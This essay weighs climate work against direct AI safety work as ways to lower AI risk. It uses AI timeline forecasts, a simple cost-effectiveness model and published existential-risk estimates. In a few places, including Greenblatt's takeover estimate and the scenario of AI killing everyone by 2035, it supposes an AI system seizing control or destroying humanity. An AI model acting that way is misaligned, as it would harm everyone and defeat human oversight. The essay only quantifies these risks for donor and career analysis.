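Climate scientists led by Christine McKenna think the usual account understates what emissions cuts can do in the near term. In *Stringent mitigation substantially reduces risk of unprecedented near-term warming rates*, they studied the chance of exceptionally fast warming between 2021 and 2040 rather than the average temperature. After allowing for natural variability, they found that cuts strict enough to meet the 1.5°C target made such warming 13 times less likely than in a scenario with no mitigation. Fast warming is dangerous because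 farmers and engineers may not adapt in time. But the world already has climate policies and is well below the no-mitigation path, so further cuts would achieve much less than this comparison suggests.

### Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

The most important recent evidence about AI timelines is about how much AI is speeding up its own development. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR found that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and thinks AI itself is the main reason the faster pace has continued.

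Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally:

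rate of improvement in methods = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

Without more computing power for experiments, a company needs four times as much research work to double the left side and nine times as much to triple it. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the work of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Anthropic staff informally estimate about 12. If faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research again, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

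Anthropic's own figures also show rapid change. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of it, but did no part fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

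The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines sharply after METR's report. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), reported that they had become only slightly shorter in August (this is Brendan Halstead, not the climate researcher John Halstead). By November, all the group's forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. The term means, roughly, an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such a system would count as advanced AI in the sense used here.

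Checks on the forecast date for the superhuman researcher give results from July 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty is treated. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

The group moved its forecast this far in three months, so it could move it back. Its new dates also depend heavily on one assessment of one company, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers might also run short of computing power for experiments, which would slow them down however fast their AI worked.

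Past forecasts are a reason not to dismiss the early dates for advanced AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of progress. In August 2025, Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

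In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. However, Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because people can check the answers, and AI may take longer to master work where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. The forecasts make advanced AI before 2030 a serious possibility, but they don't rule out the 2040s.

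### What could still make a difference in time

If advanced AI arrives in 2030, even worldwide emission cuts of 5% a year would have made the planet only about 0.01°C cooler than it would be without them. Governments would face practically the same droughts and floods. On short timelines, the damage version therefore gives almost no reason to fund mitigation, even if disasters badly weaken governments.

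Mitigation could build trust sooner, because other governments can see a climate policy long before it affects the weather. If a rich country promised to close its coal plants by 2029 and did so, it would get credit immediately. But the record of the United States and China gives little reason to expect that this trust would carry over to AI.

Some adaptation works quickly. Cash payments can help a family through the first bad harvest after the programme starts, and a drought warning system may be useful within a year or two. Larger projects are no faster than cutting emissions. McKenna's team notes that flood defences and similar structures typically take about 20 years from planning to operation. The quick measures also help poor countries most, and those countries have little control over the leading AI companies.

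Diplomacy can move even faster when governments want it to, as the American and Chinese agreements on AI in 2026 showed. Climate negotiators could work just as fast on a dispute that threatened wider cooperation, though a quick deal is least likely when relations are already bad.

Rules for geoengineering may be the most urgent climate work. Particles in the upper atmosphere cool the planet within about a year, as they did after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. A country that began spraying them could therefore cause an international crisis long before emission cuts had any visible effect. An agreement on who may decide whether to spray would be useful as soon as governments signed it. But the purpose-built aircraft that most plans rely on do not exist yet, and the worst danger, rapid warming after the spraying stops, would arise only after decades of use. So work on these rules could help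 by 2030 mostly by preventing a hasty decision or a quarrel over tests.

If advanced AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, even these measures will probably come too late unless they have already begun.

Timing matters even more for a graduate than for a donor. Someone who starts a climate career in 2027 and needs a decade to reach their best work would get there around 2037, after much of the period Ackva considers decisive. The emission cuts they helped achieve would not noticeably affect the temperature until about 2057. The damage version would therefore justify that career only if advanced AI arrived after the late 2050s. A climate diplomat might help sooner, since countries can build good relations before emission cuts affect the temperature.

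A graduate who needs ten years of training for a career in AI safety may also be ready too late to help. But research on current AI systems can be useful within months, so short timelines favour jobs where people can contribute early. They also give experienced climate negotiators a better chance than new graduates of helping with AI, because the negotiators already have skills they could use.

### If AI comes late or governments slow it down

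The case for climate work is stronger if advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2050. By then, the world would be about 0.3°C cooler under rapid emissions cuts than under current policies, and the gap would still be growing. Harvests and floods would differ somewhat between the two paths, and climate damage would have had decades to strain public finances and relations between countries. Mitigation begun now could prevent some of that strain, although the world would still be warmer than it is today.

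Advanced AI could arrive late because progress stalls or because people choose to delay it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on the pace of the most advanced AI. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated in this way. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow development, and ideally to follow an industry-wide pause with an international agreement.

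Such an agreement might have to last for decades. Under current policies the planet would warm by roughly another half a degree in the next 20 years, and countries would have to keep their promises about AI through whatever droughts, migration and disputes followed. Climate work would help AI safety here, because less warming would remove one source of pressure on the agreement.

But governments would have to agree to a slowdown first, probably within a few years if the short forecasts are right. Mitigation works too slowly to help much with that, though it could help countries keep a slowdown going. People who hope for a long slowdown therefore still have a reason to put AI diplomacy first.

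A donor who is unsure about timelines might wait to see whether AI comes late before giving to climate work. Delaying small adaptation projects does little harm beyond what they would have prevented in the meantime. Delaying mitigation does more, because carbon dioxide emitted while the donor waits will keep warming the planet for centuries. Someone who believes in the damage version and expects AI to take 25 years should want emission cuts now rather than in 15 years.

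### Electricity, data centres and the pace of AI

Climate policy could also change when advanced AI arrives. Whether a delay would make people safer depends on what they do with the extra time. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) compares the one-off danger of creating superintelligent AI with dangers that build up every year, such as nuclear war. He guesses that each extra year of safety research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point. Spread evenly over a century, Ord's estimates come to 0.001 points a year for climate change (1 in 1,000) and about 0.03 for engineered pandemics (1 in 30). On these numbers, a year's delay would remove about 30 times as much risk as it added.

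The one point is a guess that assumes researchers use the time well. McAleese also warns that AI risk could increase because of war or a "hardware overhang", in which chips pile up during a delay and allow a sudden jump in AI's abilities afterwards. A delay agreed between governments is therefore likely to be safer than one caused by a disaster or by trouble in a single country.

Cheap clean power could speed AI up, but its price matters less than the amount of electricity AI uses might suggest. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expects them to use more than twice as much by 2030. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing the most advanced models, so halving the price of electricity would cut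 that cost by 1–3%.

AI companies have trouble getting enough electricity soon enough. A climate group that helps speed up permits for solar farms, batteries and power lines may therefore help data centres open earlier, while one that blocks a new gas plant may delay them. Earlier opening would raise AI risk if it gave companies more powerful systems before safety researchers were ready. It could lower the risk if it helped a careful company stay ahead of a reckless one and the careful company used its lead to proceed cautiously.

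Public opposition to data centres works in the other direction. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, according to CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists electricity bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' concerns. The movement is only partly about climate and hardly about AI safety.

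These votes will probably move more data centres than they prevent, because the United States has more than 3,000 counties and companies can also build abroad. Moving a project could delay it by months, which would lower AI risk slightly if the delays affected all the leading companies. But moving projects could raise the risk if companies went to countries with weaker oversight, or if American companies cut corners because they feared losing their lead to China.

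If companies ran short of computing power, they would also have to decide what to cut. Soni reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research. This understates safety's share, because Anthropic classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Limits on data centres would slow dangerous work more than safety work if companies protected their safety research during a shortage, but could do the opposite if companies cut it first.

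Severe climate damage might slow AI by making the world poorer, but the effect would be very small over the next few years. A 30% loss of income by 2100, at the pessimistic end of the estimates, would lower growth by about half a percentage point a year. After five years the world would be about 2.4% poorer than otherwise. If AI investment would otherwise double every year, cutting it by the same share would delay it by less than two weeks.

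A climate disaster that shut down Taiwan's chip factories for a long time could delay AI everywhere, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 2021 Taiwan's worst drought in over half a century led chipmakers to bring in water by truck, although they kept their factories running. A long shutdown could also make governments more willing to fight over the supply of chips. Even someone who wants AI to slow down should prefer an agreement to slow it, which would not cause hunger or frighten countries into a race.

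### Would well-handled AI solve climate change?

Some people think work on AI should come first because a safe and very capable AI would deal with climate change. If they are right, the world needs climate policy mainly to limit the damage until that AI arrives.

AI already helps with climate work in modest ways. The Grantham Research Institute's *What opportunities and risks does AI present for climate action?* (2023) describes forecasts by Google DeepMind that could raise the economic value of wind power by 20% by reducing grid operators' need for storage and backup. Google also used machine learning to send 115 million flood alerts to 23 million people in 2021.

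In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) give one of the most optimistic detailed estimates. They think AI could cut annual emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2035, by improving electricity grids, meat substitutes and transport. They expect AI and data centres to add 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes, still leaving a large net cut. The world emits almost 58 billion tonnes a year, so even the highest estimate would cut only about 9% of the total.

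That estimate assumes AI much like today's. Advanced AI might do far more, because it could fit decades of research into a few years. It might find much cheaper ways to make steel and cement, or to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Carbon removal is the most important of these, since it is the only way to undo past emissions.

Physics limits how cheap carbon removal can get. The IPCC estimates that reversing 1°C of warming would require removing about 2,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $100 a tonne, well below the current cost for most machines, that would cost $220 trillion, or about two years of world economic output. Even a perfectly efficient machine would need about 280,000 terawatt-hours to separate that much gas from the air, roughly nine times the electricity the world generates in a year. Real machines need more than ten times that minimum. Ingenuity alone would not be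 enough, though a much richer world could still afford the removal over several decades.

The main objection is that people already know how to make most of the necessary emissions cuts, using working technologies such as solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars, and often choose not to. A better power line designed by AI would still need permission to be built, and fossil fuel companies could use AI to lobby against it. Inventions can sometimes spread despite political resistance, as cheap solar panels did in China and elsewhere, so the objection is weaker where AI makes the clean option cheaper and stronger for measures that will always cost somebody money, such as closing a profitable coal mine.

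Rapid growth could also offset emissions cuts. If AI made people much richer, they might fly more and eat more meat, and emissions from both are hard to eliminate. Some damage would be permanent by the time AI could help. No invention would bring back an extinct species that nobody had preserved, and an ice sheet that had started to collapse might keep melting even if temperatures fell.

The claim does weaken the long-term case for mitigation. If AI goes well and solves climate change, today's emission cuts will matter mostly for the harm they prevent in the meantime. If AI destroys civilisation, they will matter even less. They matter most if advanced AI comes late, or if it arrives safely but governments still disagree over who should pay to close coal mines. Nobody can rule out either outcome, and a government that stopped cutting emissions because it expected AI to solve the problem could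 not take back the carbon dioxide if it was wrong.

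## How large the effect on AI risk would have to be

A model with four inputs can compare climate work with direct work on AI as ways to lower AI risk:

- *p* is AI risk if the world responds to climate change reasonably well.
- *m* is the proportion by which a botched climate response raises AI risk. If *p* is 10% and *m* is 5%, a botched response raises AI risk to 10.5%.
- *b* is how much a given budget lowers the chance of a botched response when spent on climate work.
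- *d* is the proportion by which the same budget lowers AI risk when spent on AI directly.

The two ways of spending the budget then compare as follows:

AI risk removed by climate work = *p* × *m* × *b*

AI risk removed by direct work = *p* × *d*

Since *p* appears in both lines, it cancels. Climate work is the better way to lower AI risk only if *m* × *b* is greater than *d*. Someone who puts AI risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can therefore use the same test. (Direct work would also remove a little of the extra risk from a botched response, but including this would change the comparison by less than *m*.)

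### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI risk is 10%, that a botched climate response would raise it by 5%, to 10.5%, and that the budget lowers the chance of a botched response by one percentage point, say from 40% to 39%. Climate work then lowers AI risk by 0.005 percentage points (10% × 5% × 1%), or 1 in 20,000. This is a large benefit, because if an AI catastrophe killed all 8.2 billion people, the reduction would save about 410,000 lives on average.

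Direct work would match it with a *d* of 5% × 1% = 0.05%, which means lowering AI risk from 10% to 9.995%.

An *m* of 5% is a bigger effect than it sounds. Greenblatt originally estimated a 45% risk of AI takeover with roughly today's effort and a 7% risk with a strong international agreement. If the chance of such an agreement is 20%, the overall risk is 37.4%. For *m* to be 5%, a botched climate response would have to cut the chance of an agreement by a quarter, to 15%, which would raise the overall risk to 39.3%, about 5% higher. Greenblatt now expects an agreement to help less, so the same cut would give a smaller *m*.

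It is also optimistic to assume that most projects could lower the chance of a botched response by one percentage point for every $100 million spent. Donors give $6–10 billion a year to climate work, so at that rate a single year's donations would lower the chance by 60 to 100 points and nearly solve the problem. An exceptional project might achieve that rate, but a typical one can't.

The break-even figure for direct work looks easier to reach. The main AI safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion for 2026, though some of it will go to other catastrophic risks. If each $100 million lowered AI risk by 0.05% of its level, the whole year's funding would lower it by about 0.9%, from 10% to 9.91%. Climate work is the better choice in this example only if AI safety funding achieves less than that. Some people think it does, for instance because they believe safety research mostly helps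 companies sell more powerful systems. If they are right, *d* could be zero or negative, although a donor could still fund AI diplomacy instead.

The table shows what happens when the inputs change.

| Case | *p* | *m* | *b*, in percentage points | AI risk removed by climate work | Break-even *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 5% | 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05% |
| Lower AI risk | 1% | 5% | 1 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05% |
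| Higher AI risk | 50% | 5% | 1 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.05% |
| Climate matters less to AI | 10% | 0.5% | 1 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.005% |
| Less effective climate project | 10% | 5% | 0.1 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.005% |
| Both of these | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1 in 2 million | 0.0005% |
| Climate matters more and the project is better | 10% | 20% | 2 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.4% |

Errors in *m* and *b* multiply, so someone who is ten times too optimistic about each will overestimate the effect of climate work on AI risk by a factor of 100.

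Timing reduces the effect further, because *b* should include only improvements that come before governments decide how to handle advanced AI. If a project has a one-in-five chance of working in time, the break-even *d* in the original example falls from 0.05% to 0.01%.

### Adding the other benefits of climate work

Few people would fund climate work only for its effect on AI. If *c* is the existential risk that the climate budget removes in other ways, such as by making nuclear war less likely, climate work is better when:

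*m* × *b* + *c*/*p* > *d*

AI risk no longer cancels out, and the lower it is, the better climate work looks. Suppose a botched response adds 1 in 1,000 to existential risk through routes other than AI. Making a botched response one percentage point less likely then lowers existential risk by 1 in 100,000. This raises the break-even *d* from 0.05% to 0.06% if AI risk is 10%, and to 0.15% if AI risk is 1%.

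The change is much larger for someone who counts only deaths this century. Bressler's two estimates of deaths from warming by 2100 are 9 million and 83 million. If a botched response accounted for the whole difference, lowering its chance by one percentage point would save 740,000 lives on average, on top of the 410,000 saved through lower AI risk. Direct work would then need a *d* of 0.14% to save as many, or about 0.95% if AI risk were 1%.

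So even with a generous *m*, climate work in this example would save most of the lives without any effect on AI risk. Anyone moved by those lives has a good reason to support climate work without the capacity argument. If the budget were $100 million, each of the 740,000 lives would cost about $135 to save, while the best global health charities need a few thousand dollars to save one. That is another sign that $100 million would not buy a full percentage point.

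For longtermists these extra lives barely change the result.

### What published estimates imply

Most published estimates give the total existential risk that climate change adds indirectly, not *m*. Dividing that total by AI risk gives the largest share of AI risk that climate change could account for.

80,000 Hours puts the indirect risk at about 1 in 10,000. Even if all of that risk came from climate change making an AI catastrophe more likely, and AI risk were 10%, climate change would raise AI risk by only 0.1% of its level, from 10% to 10.01%. This is an average over good and bad climate responses, so *m* itself could be higher. If the chance of a botched response were 20%, *m* would be 0.5%. But even a project that made a botched response impossible would lower AI risk only by this average, about 0.1% of its level, and one that removed 1% of the problem would lower it by 0.001%.

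The next table does the same for other estimates.

| Estimate | Existential risk that climate change adds indirectly | Share of a 10% AI risk, if all of it ran through AI | Break-even *d* for a project that removes 1% of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, 2022 | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 80,000 Hours, later version | About 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 80,000 Hours, first version | At most 1 in 1,000 | At most 1% | At most 0.01% |
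| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1–10% | 0.01–0.1% |

These shares depend on *p*, because the estimates are absolute. If AI risk is about 1%, as Hilton estimates, the later 80,000 Hours estimate would be 1% of AI risk instead of 0.1%. Ord wrote that each of his estimates, including the 10% for AI, could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests the true uncertainty is larger, and points out that Ord doesn't make clear whether his AI figure includes deliberate misuse. If it doesn't, total AI risk is higher than 10% and all the shares in the table are too big.

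Ord's estimate is by far the most favourable to the capacity argument. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the strain moderate warming puts on governments and international institutions might raise the biggest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. He called this a sketch and said he would welcome a proper debate about it.

His reasoning explains why AI matters so much here. He pointed out that two unlikely disasters will rarely strike together. He also considered a one-in-20 chance of extreme warming that makes some other threat ten times worse. He put the existential risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 per century, so if they were the other threat, the warming would add only about 1 in 22,000. Raising a 10% AI risk by a tenth would add 1 in 100. If climate change is an important risk factor, that is probably because it makes the largest risks slightly worse,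 as the capacity argument supposes.

However, Ord was comparing today's world with one that has no climate problem. In that world, he said, people who now fight climate change could work on other things, and governments could use their limited willingness to cooperate elsewhere. Donors can't bring that world about. Even a successful climate response takes up talented people and diplomats' time, so part of Ord's tenth comes from having to respond at all. The difference between a good response and a botched one must be smaller, unless the botched response takes just as much effort and does more damage.

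He also worried that people would use the idea of risk factors to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, such as better education. In the model, such projects can have a fairly large *m* but a tiny *b*, because many others already work on them.

### The tenfold estimate and great-power war

Ren's forum post on climate resilience originally gave a much higher figure. He guessed that climate change multiplies existential risk by at least ten, and called that estimate conservative. This would make climate change responsible for at least nine-tenths of all existential risk.

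A commenter cited Ord's estimate that a great-power war might increase total existential risk by 10%. A tenfold rise is an increase of 900%, so Ren was treating climate change as about 90 times as important as great-power war. The commenter could imagine extreme warming or several crop failures at once leaving the world worse off than today, but didn't believe even these would make AI or engineered pandemics ten times more dangerous.

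Ren agreed, saying it would be ridiculous for AI risk to rise from 10% to 100%. He had been thinking of threats like nuclear war, where the risk might rise from 0.1–1% to 1–10%. He changed his estimate to a 10% increase in total existential risk, citing Ord's figure for great-power war.

Ord's figure doesn't support the new estimate either. He told Wiblin and colleagues that making great-power war impossible would remove "something like a tenth" of the existential risk over the next century. Ord puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. He rounded this to one percentage point. In the same conversation, he guessed that climate change was a smaller risk factor than great-power war.

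The tenth is also the share of today's risk that comes from the possibility of war, which is different from how much a war would add if it happened. If the chance of a great-power war this century is one in three, and we leave aside the harm that tension does without a war, then a war would have to raise existential risk by about a third to account for a tenth of the total. The chance is probably higher, since 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* estimates one in three before 2050 alone. With a higher chance, a war would have to add less to account for the same tenth.

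Ord's estimate can still help with the climate question if we also estimate how much of the danger of great-power war comes from climate change. Hilton guessed 1% for nuclear war. If the same is true of great-power war, climate change accounts for 1% of the tenth of total existential risk that Ord attributes to such war, or 0.1% of the total. If war raises every risk in the same proportion, climate change also accounts for 0.1% of AI risk through war, the same share as the later 80,000 Hours estimate gives. The match is weak confirmation, because Hilton wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and both results depend on guesses about how much climate change contributes to war. If climate change accounted for 10% of the danger of great-power war, its share of AI risk would be 1%.

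Estimates of the risk from war are very uncertain too. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%, a fortyfold range. This estimate excludes the damage that tension does without a war. Ord's figure predates the war in Ukraine, which he thinks made nuclear war more likely.

### What the model leaves out

A botched climate response might lower AI risk, perhaps by slowing AI development or by shocking governments into preparing for disasters. Someone who gives a 60% chance to an *m* of 5% and a 40% chance to an *m* of −5% should use the average, 1%, which lowers the break-even *d* in the original example from 0.05% to 0.01%. If harm and benefit are equally likely and equally large, there is no case for climate work as AI safety work, however large the effects are.

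The model also treats a climate response as either botched or not, but responses can fail to different degrees. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a moderate failure that raises AI risk by 5%, and a 1% chance of a severe one that raises it by 50%. Each adds the same amount to AI risk on average. Lowering the chance of the severe failure by a tenth of a percentage point would then reduce AI risk as much as lowering the chance of the moderate one by a full point. Climate donors who care about AI should therefore look for projects that help most in the worst cases. Ackva says his fund's climate grants already aim to do this.

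The size of *d* can also change. If AI safety donations outgrew the field's ability to use them, as in Chuzeville's scenario for 2028, the next $100 million might achieve very little, and even climate work with a low *m* × *b* could achieve more.

Risk factors also overlap. If climate change raises AI risk mainly by making great-power war more likely, preventing such a war would also remove most of that increase.

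### Why catastrophes can't always be judged one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes*, by the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015), found a more general problem with assessing one threat at a time. Preventing all catastrophes may be a mistake even if preventing each one on its own is worth the cost.

Suppose two catastrophes are certain to happen in the future, and each will halve what people can consume. Consumption today is 1. If society prevents neither, future consumption will be a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and in the future. Losing a dollar hurts more when people are poor, which a simple measure of welfare can capture:

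welfare = −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption in the future)

Less negative numbers are better.

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption in the future | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People facing both catastrophes would give up up to 40% of their consumption to prevent one of them. Preventing either one costs 35%, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But once people have paid for the first, they are poorer and have less to fear from the future. They would give up only 33% of what they have left to prevent the second, which is less than it costs, so the best choice is to prevent one and accept the other.

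Doing the best project first and then moving down the list can also miss the best combination. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, one large catastrophe costs a third of consumption to prevent and two smaller ones cost a fifth each. If society can prevent only one, the large one is the best choice. Preventing all three is better than preventing the large one alone, but preventing only the two smaller ones is best.

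They applied the method to seven real threats, not including AI, using numbers they describe as rough. They assumed that a climate catastrophe had a 0.4% chance of happening each year, would cut consumption by 20% on average and would cost 4% of consumption to prevent. People would pay 4.8% of consumption to prevent it, so prevention is worth the cost when considered alone. Yet the best plan leaves it out and prevents five of the other six threats. If people mind severe losses more, they would pay 18%, and the best plan includes preventing climate catastrophe but drops bioterrorism.

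This problem matters more for governments than for donors. It arises when projects, separately or together, are large enough to make a whole society noticeably poorer. A donation of $10,000 or even $100 million is far too small to do that, so comparing *m* × *b* with *d* is still the right test for a donor. A full response to climate change is large enough, since Climate Policy Initiative's lowest estimate of the investment required is 5% to 6% of world economic output, though much of that would pay for itself or replace spending on fossil fuels. On Martin and Pindyck's rough numbers, a society that had paid to prevent a climate catastrophe should take on another project only if its benefits exceeded its costs by at least 5%, or by about 80% if people mind severe losses more. AI safety costs so little that it could pass either test even if it reduced AI risk only slightly.

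Their method can also represent the capacity argument. They show how to assess one policy that makes two catastrophes less likely by different amounts, as climate work would if it reduced both climate damage and AI risk. The effect on AI then counts as an extra benefit of climate policy, and a government can include it without deciding which problem is more important.

The method fits extinction less well. In the example, the second catastrophe makes it more valuable to prevent the first, because the survivors will be poorer and will need what they have left. If AI kills everyone in 2035, nobody will benefit from a cooler climate in 2080. A 10% chance of extinction before the benefits arrive makes long-term climate work worth about 10% less. *Welfare costs of catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) extended the method to disasters that kill people by converting deaths into an equivalent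 loss of consumption. That works for a pandemic with many survivors, but it can't value all the generations that extinction would prevent.
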